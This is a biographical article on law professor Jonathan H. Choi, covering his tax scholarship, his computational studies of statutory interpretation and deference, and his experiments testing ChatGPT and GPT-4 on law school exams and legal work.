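# Jonathan H. Choi: from tax law to empirical research on AI in law

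## Education, legal practice and early tax scholarship

Jonathan H. Choi is the James Carr Professor of Law at Washington University in St. Louis. He studies taxation, the interpretation of statutes and the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in law. He became widely known in January 2023, when he and three colleagues reported how ChatGPT had done on law school exams. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

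### From computer science to tax practice

Choi graduated from Dartmouth College in 2011 with majors in computer science, economics and philosophy. His computer science thesis, listed with high honours in his curriculum vitae (Choi 2026), dealt with k-exclusion, the problem of letting at most k processes use a shared resource at once. In his solution, the number of slow accesses to remote memory grows only with the logarithm of k.

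Choi graduated in 2014 from Yale Law School, where he was an editor of the *Yale Law Journal*. He then spent four years as a tax associate at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a New York law firm. He was a fellow at New York University School of Law from 2018 to 2020, and the University of Minnesota Law School hired him as an associate professor in the fall of 2020.

Choi, a Canadian, explained why he chose tax in *At the Intersection of Tax & Tech*, a profile that Minnesota's alumni magazine ran that season. He told Frisch that he had been surprised by how much of American social policy, from affordable housing to renewable energy, runs through the tax code. Philosophy courses had also interested him in how taxation relates to justice and fairness. He had always wanted to teach, but he had enjoyed practice too: "I've almost never met an unhappy tax lawyer." He described his research method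 as programming computers to analyse far more cases and statutes than he and an assistant could read. This is a form of natural language processing (NLP), the analysis of text by computer, which ranges from counting terms to running language models. His two main doctrinal articles on tax, however, rely on ordinary legal argument.

### How courts read the tax code

The Internal Revenue Code is the federal tax statute. The Treasury Department writes regulations under it, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), part of the Treasury, publishes further guidance and audits taxpayers. A taxpayer who disputes the outcome can go to the Tax Court, a specialised federal court, and the losing side can appeal to a circuit court, whose judges are generalists. From 1984 to 2024, courts followed *Chevron* deference, under which they accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

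Judges disagree about how to read the Code, as they do about other statutes. Textualism means reading a statute chiefly by the ordinary meaning of its words, making little or no use of legislative history such as committee reports. Purposivism means reading it in light of what the legislature was trying to achieve, using legislative history as evidence of that aim. Textualists and purposivists both use canons of construction, which are rules of thumb for reading statutes. A substantive canon is a presumption drawn from legal values rather than from language. Under the rule of lenity, for example, courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

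One popular definition of a tax shelter is a transaction that complies with the text of a tax statute but not with its purpose. Courts have long fought shelters with anti-abuse doctrines, judge-made rules that deny tax benefits to abusive transactions even when they comply with the text of the tax code. Under the substance-over-form doctrine, a court taxes a deal according to what it really is. Under the step transaction doctrine, a court treats a series of linked steps as one. The economic substance doctrine requires the taxpayer to have a substantial non-tax purpose and the transaction to have a substantial non-tax economic effect.

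### Anti-abuse doctrines as presumptions

The economic substance test depends on the taxpayer's facts, regardless of which tax statute is at issue. Choi (2020), in *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, traced the problems with such doctrines to this feature. Suppose an investor buys into a wind farm solely for the renewable energy credits. She has no purpose apart from tax, so a judge applying the test strictly would deny her the credits. That would be poor policy, because Congress offers such credits to attract people who would not otherwise invest. A larger pool of investors lowers the returns a project must promise, whereas a credit open only to people who would have invested anyway is a windfall. Most courts therefore decline to apply the doctrine to incentive credits. But the test contains no exception for them, and judges have no consistent theory for weighing a statute's purpose against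 a rigid common law rule, so some apply the doctrine oddly and others ignore it.

The rise of textualism made matters worse, because a judge who uses an unwritten rule to deny a benefit that the words of the Code grant appears to be legislating. In a 2017 case, *Summa Holdings*, the Sixth Circuit mocked the substance-over-form doctrine with the remark that "'Form' is 'substance' when it comes to law." The next year, in *Benenson v. Commissioner of IRS*, a case about the same tax strategy, Judge Stahl (2018) refused to let the IRS recast a transaction involving two taxpayers' retirement accounts, finding that it violated neither the letter nor the purpose of the statute. Choi worried that attacks on the doctrines encourage taxpayers to try questionable deals in the hope that no doctrine will apply.

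He proposed treating the doctrines as substantive canons. A court would first ask whether the facts trigger an anti-abuse doctrine. If they do, it would presume that the tax benefit is unavailable, then ask whether the statute's text or purpose rebuts that presumption. The wind farm investor still fails the economic substance test, so the presumption arises. But the credit is meant to attract investors like her, which rebuts the presumption, so she keeps the credit. A taxpayer who manufactures a paper loss under a provision with no such aim could not rebut the presumption.

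Choi argued that textualists should accept the doctrines because they are background norms. The staff experts who draft tax bills know them, as do regulators, judges and practitioners, so the best reading of the statutory text already takes them into account. He would test a disputed doctrine by whether it is widely accepted as a background norm, and he suggested checking this with surveys or historical research. His appendix catalogues the canons from tax cases, but court opinions are better evidence of what judges accept than of what drafters in Congress have in mind, so the surveys would matter a good deal to his argument.

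Kristin Hickman, who later joined Choi in the ChatGPT exam study, reviewed a draft in 2019 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work. She found it interesting and thorough but hesitated over when courts should apply the presumption. Some judges and scholars regard substantive canons as tie-breakers, for use only when everything else leaves a statute in doubt. Choi put the presumption at the start of the analysis. Hickman responded "Well, perhaps" to his argument that this is closer to how courts already behave and that textualists use canons as "safety valves" against absurd results.

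Promoters design tax shelters to fit clear text, so a canon that applies only when the text is unclear would miss most of them. Congress did not settle whether the doctrine applies to clear text when it wrote the economic substance test into the Code in 2010, because it told courts to decide whether the doctrine is relevant as if the new section did not exist. When Hickman wrote, a taxpayer in *Tucker v. Commissioner* was asking the Supreme Court to rule that the doctrine is only a tool for interpreting tax laws and cannot displace unambiguous ones. As she noted, that position would make the doctrine a tie-breaker, even though it shares Choi's premise that the doctrine belongs to statutory interpretation.

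### When statutory purpose runs out

In *Beyond Purposivism in Tax Law*, Choi (2022) argued that a statute's purpose alone is not enough to distinguish a tax shelter from tax planning that everyone accepts. Some tax scholars had proposed replacing the anti-abuse doctrines with a direct inquiry into what Congress wanted. These scholars were purposivists, as most tax scholars are, and Choi considers himself one too.

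His main example was a shelter that Black & Decker used in 1998. The company put $561 million in cash into a new corporation, which also took on about $560 million of expected health claims from Black & Decker's employees. That left the new corporation worth roughly $1 million, and Black & Decker sold it for that sum. Under the Code's rules on "basis", the figure from which the tax system measures gain or loss, the company valued its stake at the full $561 million of cash and claimed a loss of about $560 million. Critics said that Congress had never contemplated such a use of the rules. Choi agreed, but thought that the argument proved too much, because Congress had not contemplated a number of respectable strategies either:

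- In a "double-dummy" merger, the shareholders of two companies swap their stock for shares in a new holding company. They pay no tax, thanks to a section written with the formation of new businesses in mind, although another section deals specifically with mergers.
- A business that keeps its accounts on a cash basis can pay January's rent in December and deduct it a year early. The records of the 1913 and 1918 revenue acts contain almost nothing on whether Congress wanted this.
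- Since 1996, "check-the-box" regulations have let many businesses choose whether to pay tax as corporations or as partnerships. The corporate income tax dates from 1909, and the first state law on limited liability companies from 1977, so the original purpose of the tax offers little help.

Some scholars fill such gaps with general principles that they find in the structure of the Code. Choi doubted that the Code contains such principles. Congress enacted it piecemeal, through a series of compromises, and the supposed principles have exceptions or conflict with one another. One of them is that a gain or loss should affect tax only once it is "realized" through an event such as a sale. This arguably favours Black & Decker, which had made a sale.

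The computer maker Compaq bought Royal Dutch Petroleum stock for $887.6 million shortly before a dividend and immediately sold it back to the same party, without the right to the dividend, for $868.4 million. It collected a $22.5 million dividend, paid $3.4 million of Dutch tax on it and claimed a US credit for that tax. The credit turned a losing trade into a gain of $1.25 million, after $1.5 million in transaction costs. Shannon McCormack, whose version of tax purposivism Choi considered the most complete, carefully studied the history of the foreign tax credit and concluded that Compaq deserved it. Critics complained that Compaq had spent money shuffling paper at the expense of other taxpayers, and Choi thought a theory that approved the deal had lost sight of what people mean by a shelter. He therefore proposed to define a shelter as a transaction that violates "the normative preferences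 of tax experts". A specific purpose would still control wherever an interpreter could find one, so experts could not overrule Congress whenever they liked.

Choi described two ways to decide cases where no one can identify a specific statutory purpose. A pragmatic interpreter picks the reading with the best policy results. A doctrinalist applies settled canons, including the presumptions from his earlier article. Black & Decker's transaction fails the economic substance test because the company conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that tax avoidance was its only motive, and no specific purpose saves it. Prepaid rent passes because cash actually changes hands, and double-dummy mergers pass because real companies combine. But the canons sometimes give the wrong result. Check-the-box elections would fail some of them, while corporate inversions, in which a foreign company acquires an American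 one and the group then shifts profits abroad, would pass, although Choi considered them harmful.

His solution was to divide the work by timing. When the Treasury writes rules for the future, it should rely on policy judgment, since a published rule tells taxpayers where they stand. When a court or the IRS judges a deal already done, it should rely on doctrine, since people need to be able to predict the result. Choi conceded that the scheme works only if judges and officials follow it. He also did not assume that the Treasury uses its freedom well. In a 2023 review, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Choi Reviews Admin Law And The Crisis Of Tax Administration*, he wrote that tax guidance abounds with apparent giveaways to taxpayers. He relied on *Chevron* deference to show that agencies already had room for policy judgments. The end of *Chevron* deference in 2024 weakens the legal basis for the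 rulemaking half of his scheme, but the argument about fair notice does not depend on it.

### Replies from Zelenak and Avi-Yonah

Lawrence Zelenak of Duke, a fellow purposivist, admired the article but thought its central puzzle came from a poor definition of a tax shelter. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Tax Shelters*, Zelenak (2023) defined a shelter as a transaction that offsets unrelated income with an artificial tax loss, meaning one with little or no economic loss behind it. Burning $10,000 in cash would not qualify even if the loss were deductible, because a taxpayer in the 37 percent bracket would save $3,700 in tax and end up $6,300 poorer. It would be a shelter if he could claim the loss and keep the money. By this definition, Choi's three accepted strategies are not shelters, but some legal arrangements are, including the deduction for home mortgage interest.

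This resolves the puzzle about the label, but it does not determine which transactions a court should disallow, since a shelter in Zelenak's sense may be valid. Black & Decker also does not fit the basic definition neatly because, as Zelenak acknowledged in a footnote, the health claims were a real cost that the company was trying to deduct early.

That detail leads to Zelenak's most damaging point, that Choi had examined the wrong provision. Choi had looked for a purpose in the rules on basis, found no clear answer and concluded that purpose could not decide the case. Zelenak thought that a closer study of the facts would have led Choi to the all-events test, which lets a company like Black & Decker deduct an expense only once events have fixed the liability and the amount is reasonably certain. The shelter was a way around that test. If Zelenak is right, specific purposes may settle more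 cases than Choi allowed, although this does not explain Compaq or prepaid rent.

Zelenak also objected to ranking unelected experts above Congress. Nearly all tax experts condemn the rule that wipes out tax on gains when the owner of an asset dies, yet Congress plainly intends it. Choi concedes that clear purposes control, which answers this example. In unclear cases, Zelenak would ask what the enacting Congress would have done had it foreseen the transaction, and would presume that it would have wanted good tax policy unless the evidence suggests otherwise. He admitted that this is speculative and that experts may conclude remarkably often that Congress would have agreed with them. The two methods would probably give the same answer in many cases. Choi and Zelenak would still disagree about whether interpreters must present themselves as agents of the legislature, which matters more to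 judges than to the Treasury.

Reuven Avi-Yonah of the University of Michigan doubted that any interpretive method would be enough. In *A Response to Professor Choi’s Beyond Purposivism in Tax Law*, Avi-Yonah (2023) called on Congress to enact a general anti-abuse rule, and he developed the case in a later column for *Tax Notes*. He argued there that the economic substance doctrine looks at the taxpayer's purpose when it should look at Congress's. Well-advised taxpayers can satisfy the doctrine by documenting a business reason and adding a small chance of a large profit. They can also include the tax-driven step in a genuine deal, so that the transaction as a whole has a business purpose. Choi had acknowledged this last problem, raised by the tax lawyer David Hariton, and answered that it affects every method of interpretation.

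Closing loopholes one at a time does not work well either. After deals like Compaq's, Congress required investors to hold stock for a minimum period before claiming credits for foreign tax on dividends. Taxpayers switched to interest and royalties, so Congress had to legislate again.

Avi-Yonah proposes a statute that would extend an existing Treasury regulation against abuse of the partnership tax rules to the whole Code. Textualist judges could then strike down a shelter on the basis of enacted words. He wrote that countries with such rules, including Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, have far fewer shelters, but he cited no figures, and those countries differ from the United States in other ways too. His claim that a regulation is not enough has better support. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, written for the company Pimlico LLC, Temkin, Spiro and colleagues (2026) asked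 the Supreme Court to review the partnership regulation, which they called "anti-textual". A statute would meet that objection, but judges would still have to decide which transactions abuse a provision, and where the provision's purpose is obscure they would face the difficulty Choi described.

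## Computational studies of legal interpretation, 2019 to 2024

Choi's doctrinal articles dealt with how judges and officials should read the tax code. While he was a fellow at New York University, he also began to measure how they actually read it. He told Frisch that writing programs for the task let him "do it in a consistent and replicable way". When he moved to Minnesota in August 2020 to teach corporate law and federal income tax, the law school's dean, Garry Jenkins, welcomed him as a rising scholar in tax law and the computational analysis of law.

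### A century of tax guidance

Most scholars of administrative law thought that agencies should be more purposivist than courts, and many believed that *Chevron* deference let agencies choose whichever reasonable reading made the best policy. There was little evidence of how agencies interpreted statutes in practice, beyond a 2013 survey of officials and a study of the National Labor Relations Board. *An Empirical Study of Statutory Interpretation in Tax Law* (Choi 2020) compared how the IRS and the courts interpreted the same statutes. Tax law suited this comparison because the IRS has published its guidance in a bulletin since 1919, and the Tax Court, in operation since 1942, hears about 97 percent of federal tax cases. Choi converted 182,535 pages of the bulletin to text, removed the statutes and committee reports that the IRS had reprinted there, and added 470,099 court opinions from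 a Harvard database.

To gauge indirectly whether judges were textualist or purposivist, Choi counted mentions of the tools that each approach favours. His purposivist list contains terms for committee reports, hearings and other legislative history, while his textualist list contains dictionaries, "plain meaning" and linguistic canons. Two more lists separate "normative" language, which appeals to goals such as fairness or efficient administration, from "statutory" language, meaning sentences that pair a word like "interpret" with a word like "Code" or "Congress". For most lists, the score is the number of hits divided by the number of words in the opinion, so sixteen references to legislative history in an 8,000-word opinion give a score of 0.002. Dividing by length matters because longer opinions have more room for every kind of term, and Tax Court opinions have grown longer.

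On this measure, policy language in IRS guidance rose steeply after the 1980s and peaked after 2011, while statutory language had been declining since the 1920s. The Tax Court's mix of the two stayed roughly the same throughout. The timing at the IRS fits the idea that *Chevron* encouraged policymaking, but Choi listed several other possible explanations. Cost-benefit analysis was introduced in 1981. During the 1980s, the IRS also moved the drafting of regulations from lawyers skilled in interpretation to specialists in particular areas of tax. As officials settled basic questions about the Code, they had less left to interpret. The normative list also includes words such as "clarity" and "complexity", which can appear in routine procedural guidance, so part of the rise may have little to do with policy argument.

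The results on textualism are harder to explain away because the IRS and the Tax Court moved in opposite directions. The IRS took up legislative history between the 1920s and about 1950 and never joined the courts' later shift to textualism. Choi's explanation was that the agency helps Congress draft tax bills and knows what the drafters intended. The Tax Court, like other federal courts, adopted textualist tools in the 1980s and 1990s, although its use of legislative history fell about a decade later than theirs. Circuit courts review its legal rulings afresh, so a purposivist Tax Court would risk reversal.

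Choi took this as support for treating the Tax Court as an ordinary court, whose rulings deserve no special deference on appeal. He conceded in a footnote that the argument is partly circular, since the Tax Court may behave like a court because other courts treat it as one.

### Telling courts and judges apart

Choi next tested whether the Tax Court has its own variety of textualism. He counted how often each opinion from 2004 to 2018 used each interpretive tool, then trained a classifier on 80 percent of the opinions to predict from these counts which court had written them. He tested it on the other 20 percent and repeated the process five times with different splits. The classifier distinguished Tax Court opinions from federal district court opinions with 77.2 percent accuracy, and from opinions of the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government, with 71.7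 percent accuracy. Guessing would have scored 50 percent because Choi had balanced the samples.

By the classifier's weights, committee reports, *Chevron* and the canon that related sections should be read together point to the Tax Court, while congressional hearings and the canon of avoiding constitutional problems point to the district courts. Much of this difference reflects the cases themselves, because the Tax Court rarely faces a constitutional question and an agency is a party to every dispute it hears. Choi acknowledged that he could not separate courts "doing different things" from courts "doing things differently", a distinction he borrowed from the legal scholar Aaron Bruhl.

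The party of the appointing president was also related to a judge's method. After controlling for the year of the opinion, the year of the judge's appointment and the winner of the case, Choi estimated that Democratic appointees use 26.6 percent more purposivist terms and 6.99 percent fewer textualist terms than Republican appointees. The first result is statistically significant at the 99 percent level. The second is significant only at the 90 percent level and rests on a small number of opinions, because about 93 percent of Tax Court opinions contain no textualist terms. The raw figures suggest the opposite pattern, since the three judges who used textualist tools most were all appointees of President Obama and the two who cited legislative history most were Republican appointees. But Obama's appointees were also recent arrivals, who joined the court when textualism was in fashion. Whether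 the taxpayer or the IRS won had no significant relationship with method, though Choi noted that this does not prove that method never decides a case.

All these results depend on word counts, which cannot show whether a judge approved of a cited tool or whether the tool settled the outcome. Choi's main safeguard was to compare each institution with its own past, which works if citation habits stay constant. He found some evidence that they do. Judges might once have applied a Latin canon without naming it, but they can hardly cite a dictionary without using the word, and references to dictionaries followed much the same trend as the other textualist terms. He also read forty Tax Court opinions to check that the terms meant what he had assumed. These checks make the trends credible as descriptions but do not establish their causes. Choi (2020) said in a post for Harvard's Caselaw Access Project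 that he was already working on a test of *Chevron*'s causal effect.

### What deference does to regulations

*Chevron* applied to every federal agency at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare. In *Legal Analysis, Policy Analysis, and the Price of Deference*, Choi (2021) used a later change in tax law to make a comparison. Some courts had given a weaker form of deference, named after the 1979 case *National Muffler*, to "interpretative" tax regulations, which the Treasury issues under its general authority to write rules. In *Mayo Foundation v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that *Chevron* applied to them as well. Choi treated this decision as a natural experiment, with interpretative tax regulations as the treatment group and all other regulations as the control group. If policy language rose only in the treatment group after 2011, *Mayo* would be a more likely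 cause than a general trend, which would probably affect both groups.

*Legal Analysis, Policy Analysis, and the Price of Deference* uses data on 69,956 regulations and attributes several large changes to *Mayo*. In the preambles that the Treasury publishes to explain its new tax rules, language about normative goals increased by 137.3 percent and language about the underlying statute fell by 48.5 percent. The preambles also became 18.9 percent longer, and their discussion of public comments became 35.8 percent more intense.

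To explain the last two results, Choi proposed that agencies regard procedural effort as the "price" of deference. An agency has little reason to answer hundreds of comments if a judge will decide afresh what the statute means. It has more reason if careful procedure will lead the judge to accept its reading. More deference therefore gives agencies more reason to be careful, though one might have expected agencies that trust the courts to defer to be less careful.

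*How Does Chevron Shape Agency Rulemaking?*, an earlier draft that Choi presented at the University of Oregon in September 2020, reported a 74.2 percent rise in policy language and a 56.9 percent fall in statutory language across 66,691 regulations. The two procedural effects were close to the published ones. Every effect had the same direction in both versions, but the rise in policy language nearly doubled between draft and publication, so its direction is more reliable than its exact size.

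In *On the History of the Chevron / National Muffler Deference Kerfuffle* (2021), Jack Townsend, who writes a blog and a textbook on tax procedure, challenged the premise that *Mayo* was a sharp turning point. Some courts had already applied *Chevron* to tax regulations, and both *Chevron* and *National Muffler* depend on whether the agency's reading is reasonable. The Seventh Circuit had called the gap between them "a distinction without a difference". Before *Mayo*, Townsend had predicted that courts would settle on *Chevron* and that this would seldom change a result.

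If Townsend is right, the treatment in the experiment was weak, so the large response is puzzling. The Treasury's lawyers may have responded to certainty about the standard, even if few cases would have come out differently. They may also have responded to the principle in *Mayo* that tax regulations deserve the same treatment as other agencies' regulations. Critics had long accused the Treasury of neglecting ordinary rulemaking procedures. They included Kristin Hickman, whom Choi had thanked in print before joining her faculty. The Treasury may have written longer preambles and answered comments more fully as much to satisfy these critics as to earn deference.

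The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright*. If the effects Choi found now reverse, agencies should write more about statutes and less about policy, and put less effort into procedure. The prediction about procedure is less certain, because courts may still give weight to an agency's informed judgment under the older *Skidmore* doctrine, so a thorough preamble may still help to persuade a judge. Evidence on such questions is beginning to appear. The law professor Daniel Deacon has drafted a report on regulatory preambles for the Administrative Conference of the United States, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Forthcoming ACUS Paper Explores Whether Agency Experts Are “Unbothered” By Loper Bright* (2026).

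*Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026), a much larger study than Choi's, used language models to code how agencies fared in about 500,000 published cases from the Supreme Court and the courts of appeals, going back to 1875. Agencies did not consistently win more often when the law became more deferential, either after 1937 or after *Chevron*. This does not necessarily contradict Choi, who measured what agencies write rather than how often they win in court. An agency that expects deference may adopt bolder readings, and its win rate may then stay the same although its behaviour has changed. Stiglitz recognised this possibility and calculated best- and worst-case bounds for such problems, but still thought it likely that formal doctrine matters little to outcomes, because busy courts defer in routine cases anyway and find a way around any doctrine in the cases they care about.

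*Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, an earlier count of 1,558 agency interpretations from 2003 to 2013, suggests the opposite. Agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when the court applied *Chevron* than when it did not. This is weaker evidence of causation, because judges who already favoured the agency may have been more willing to apply the doctrine. The two counts do not settle how much *Chevron* changed decisions, and neither tests Choi's finding about the drafting of rules.

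### Measuring whether a text is clear

Choi's third study moved from how judges interpret texts to whether the words are clear enough for textualists to rely on as they do. If a text is unclear, judges may consult legislative history or, in a contract dispute, evidence from outside the document. *Measuring Clarity in Legal Text* (Choi 2024) distinguished two reasons why a text may seem unclear. The judge may lack information about how people use the words, or the words may not settle the question. More data can solve only the first problem. This distinction matters for corpus linguistics, in which researchers search large collections of real text (corpora) for evidence of ordinary meaning, or what the words would convey to an ordinary reader.

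Choi's method uses word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. An algorithm works through a corpus and adjusts the lists until words that people use in similar ways have similar numbers. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. For words with the lists a and b, the formula is:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

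Here ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². If two words have only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24, both arrows have length 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is zero. Real embeddings have many more numbers per word, but the arithmetic is the same.

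To give similarity scores a point of comparison, Choi used a famous example by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but other things are debatable. Choi computed the similarity of various words to "vehicle", and the scores were 0.794 for "car", 0.688 for "truck", 0.624 for "airplane", 0.199 for "canoe" and 0.095 for "crutches". He could then compare these with scores for the words in a real dispute, such as whether "representatives" in the Voting Rights Act includes elected judges. *Computational Corpus Linguistics* (Choi 2024), which describes the same approach, compares most real cases to asking whether a bicycle is a vehicle.

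He also checked the scale against a survey by Kevin Tobia of Georgetown, who had asked ordinary people what counts as a vehicle. In that survey, 97 percent said a truck is a vehicle and 45 percent said a canoe is. Choi ranked fourteen items by each method, and the correlation was 0.857, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the scores put vehicles in a sensible order, but it does not show where a court should draw the line. Small gaps in the scores also don't mean much. "Automobile" scored 0.648, well below "car" and slightly below "helicopter" at 0.654, although an automobile is clearly a vehicle.

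Choi concluded that legal text is frequently indeterminate and less objective than many textualists believe. The scores also varied substantially between large, reputable corpora, which casts doubt on the idea of a single ordinary meaning. This variation supports his case against textualist confidence, but it is a problem for his own method, since a judge could get a different answer by choosing a different corpus. Selection is also a problem, because disputes that reach court will include an unusual number of unclear texts. People seldom litigate over whether a car is a vehicle, and clear wording may settle many questions before anyone sues.

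### Tobia's reply

Tobia (2024), in *Algorithmic Interpretation*, read the article in two ways. On one reading, experts could use similarity scores to decide whether a particular text is clear, a use he rejected. On the other, the scores are a tool for testing the assumptions of textualism, which he welcomed.

His main objection was that the scores leave out context. This kind of embedding gives "bank" the same list of numbers whether it means a riverside or a lender. Context also affects clarity. A ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" covers bicycles less clearly than a ban on "skateboards, scooters, or any other vehicles", although both use the word "vehicles". In one of Choi's test cases, a Florida federal court had struck down the Biden administration's mask rule for public transport, largely because of how it interpreted "sanitation" in a public health statute. Choi found no decisive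 answer in the word. But the provision as a whole may still be clear, because "sanitation" appears in a list that ends with "other measures" and follows a sentence granting broad power to prevent the spread of disease.

Tobia also tried other words in an embedding built from Wikipedia. "Red" scored 0.286 for similarity to "color", while "magenta" scored 0.452. "Dog" scored 0.607 for "animal", and "bear" only 0.372. "Airplane" scored 0.585 for "vehicle", higher than any colour he tried scored for "color". These figures show that the same score may mean different things on different scales. This is a serious problem for Choi's conclusion about real cases, because Choi had used the vehicle scale to judge words from other fields. Red is certainly a colour but scored low, so a low or middling score does not establish that a legal term is indeterminate. Tobia selected the examples himself, so they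 cannot show how often the method goes wrong.

The two scholars disagreed less about what courts should do. Choi had written that the method was "not quite" ready for judges and should be left to experts who understand its limits. Tobia went further, saying that judges should never decide whether a text is clear by comparing scores for pairs of words. Someone has to choose the corpus, the embedding, the words to compare and the cutoff, and an interpreter who makes those choices after seeing the results can pick the ones that produce a preferred answer.

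Choi thought that embeddings could expose weak assumptions. If a word has one ordinary meaning, dictionaries, surveys, corpora and embeddings should agree on it. If they disagree, either one of the methods is unreliable or the word has no single ordinary meaning. This seems to be the best use of Choi's study, because it does not require the embedding scores to be right in any particular case.

The linguist Stefan Gries, who had joined Tobia in criticising the mask decision, defended embeddings in *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation* (2025), arguing that they are easier to replicate than LLMs. Choi had suggested that models such as ChatGPT, which take context into account, were the natural next step, and he later studied how reliable they are as legal interpreters.

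## Testing ChatGPT and GPT-4 with Minnesota colleagues, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, just before final exams at the University of Minnesota Law School. Nelson recounts in *Four Professors Reflect on their Globally Reported ChatGPT Experiment* that professors there were emailing each other about the chatbot when Choi proposed testing it on real exams against real students.

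Choi wrote the first paper with three colleagues. Kristin Hickman, who had reviewed his work on anti-abuse doctrines, specialises in tax and administrative law. Amy Monahan works on employee benefits, and Daniel Schwarcz on insurance law and, more recently, AI. Choi generated answers with ChatGPT, while the other three drew on their experience as graders and compared its answers with their students' work. Schwarcz then became Choi's most frequent collaborator on AI. The two wrote a study of AI-assisted exams and a practical guide for lawyers, and Monahan joined them for a randomized trial of legal work.

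### Four law school exams

For *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (2023), Choi, Hickman and colleagues gave ChatGPT 95 multiple-choice questions and 12 essay questions from four courses. They used a standard prompt for each question and did not edit the answers. The essay prompts asked for concise writing in an academic tone. For longer essays, Choi first requested an introduction and a table of contents, then each section in turn. They shuffled ChatGPT's exams in with the students', and the three graders marked them without knowing which were ChatGPT's. The tax exam was all multiple choice, so it did not need blind grading.

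| Course | Format | ChatGPT's grade | Rank in class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Law | Essays and multiple choice | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee Benefits | Essays | B- | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | Multiple choice | C- | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | Essays and multiple choice | C- | 75th of 75 |

ChatGPT averaged a C+, enough to pass but low enough to put a student on academic probation. The ranks are more informative than the grades, because Minnesota sets its course averages at about a B+ and its instructors rarely give a D or an F. Hickman told Nelson that ChatGPT had done "acceptably but not well". It was up against strong students, however, at a school where 99 percent of 2022 graduates had passed the bar exam on their first attempt.

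ChatGPT wrote well-organised essays and usually stated the law correctly. It gave a solid account of when ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefit plans, overrides state law, and beat the class average on a technical short-answer question about the same statute. It was weakest at spotting issues and applying rules to facts. In one constitutional law question it clearly identified only one of five issues. In torts it wrote that liability depended on whether the defendant had caused the injury, but never considered whether the facts showed that he had. It rarely invented cases, perhaps because the prompts told it not to.

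ChatGPT did worse on multiple-choice questions, where it averaged the 7th percentile, than on essays, where it averaged the 17th. Much of the trouble was arithmetic. On the tax exam it answered 8 of 29 mathematical questions correctly, about as many as it would have by guessing, and 16 of the 31 others. Choi and his colleagues also tried two prompting techniques that had worked in earlier research. ChatGPT answered 44 of 95 questions correctly when asked for a chain of reasoning and 47 when asked to rank its top three choices, compared with 51 when given a plain request. These differences were not statistically significant.

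The grading may not have been fully blind. The graders knew that one of the exams came from ChatGPT, and they may have guessed which, because its prose had no typos and was, the authors wrote, "perhaps even suspiciously" clear for a timed exam. This could not have affected the multiple-choice scores, which were the weaker part of ChatGPT's performance.

The paper appeared online in January 2023 and drew press attention as far away as China, India and Korea. NBC Nightly News covered it on 24 January, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *NBC Nightly News Quotes Paper by Profs. Choi, Hickman, Monahan and Schwarcz* (2023). Some headlines focused on the passing grade, such as FOX 9's *ChatGPT goes to University of Minnesota law school and passes final exams*. Choi was more interested in what lawyers could do with ChatGPT. He told Reuters that a lawyer could use it "to produce a rough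 first draft", a comment reprinted in Above the Law's *It Turns Out ChatGPT Wouldn't Be the Best Law Student* (2023). Monahan also saw it as a starting point for writing. Hickman expected some professors to return to timed, in-class exams without internet access, and Schwarcz thought law schools would have to teach students to use such tools, as they already did with legal databases.

### Students with GPT-4

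Choi and his colleagues predicted in the exam paper that a person working with ChatGPT would "almost certainly" do better than ChatGPT alone. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) tested how students performed with help from GPT-4, the more capable model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Students first took an exam unaided. According to JDJournal, a trade news site, a selected group then trained in using GPT-4 for legal analysis and took another exam with its help. The participants included undergraduates, who answered basic legal questions, and upper-level law students, who answered more complex ones.

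GPT-4 significantly improved scores on simple multiple-choice questions. Undergraduates gained little on average on straightforward essays, and law students gained even less on complex ones. But the weakest students rose by about 45 percentile points with GPT-4, while the strongest fell by about 20. Schwarcz attributed the decline to strong students relying on the AI's framing of a question instead of assessing the question independently.

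Some of this pattern may be due to regression to the mean rather than AI. A student who comes bottom in one exam has often had a bad day as well as a weak grasp of the subject, and tends to do better next time, while the top student tends to do worse. This exaggerates any levelling effect unless a comparison group corrects for it. Choi and Schwarcz acknowledged limitations in how they measured the effect, and later cited their own study as an example of research with imperfectly matched groups. The direction of the finding is plausible, but the figures of 45 and 20 points are less certain.

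They also graded exams that GPT-4 had written alone. It performed like a mediocre student with basic prompts, but with the best prompts it outperformed the average student, whether or not the student had GPT-4's help. The prediction in the first paper was therefore wrong, at least for exams, and Choi and Schwarcz suggested that it might be better to leave people out of certain tasks. Exams favour that conclusion because they supply all the facts and no client depends on the answer. The article appeared in volume 73 of the *Journal of Legal Education* in 2025, although Choi's CV gives volume 72.

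In *AI Tools for Lawyers* (2023), Schwarcz and Choi gave practical advice on using language models for legal research and writing. They argued that lawyers can use their ordinary professional skills to refine and check the models' output.

### A randomized trial of legal tasks

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz moved from exams to the kind of work junior lawyers do. They ran what they described as the first randomized controlled trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, 59 Minnesota law students and recent graduates each completed four tasks. They drafted a federal court complaint, a contract between a homeowner and a housepainter, and a page of an employee handbook on breaks for pumping breast milk. They also wrote a memo advising a client whether to put an allergen warning on a product.

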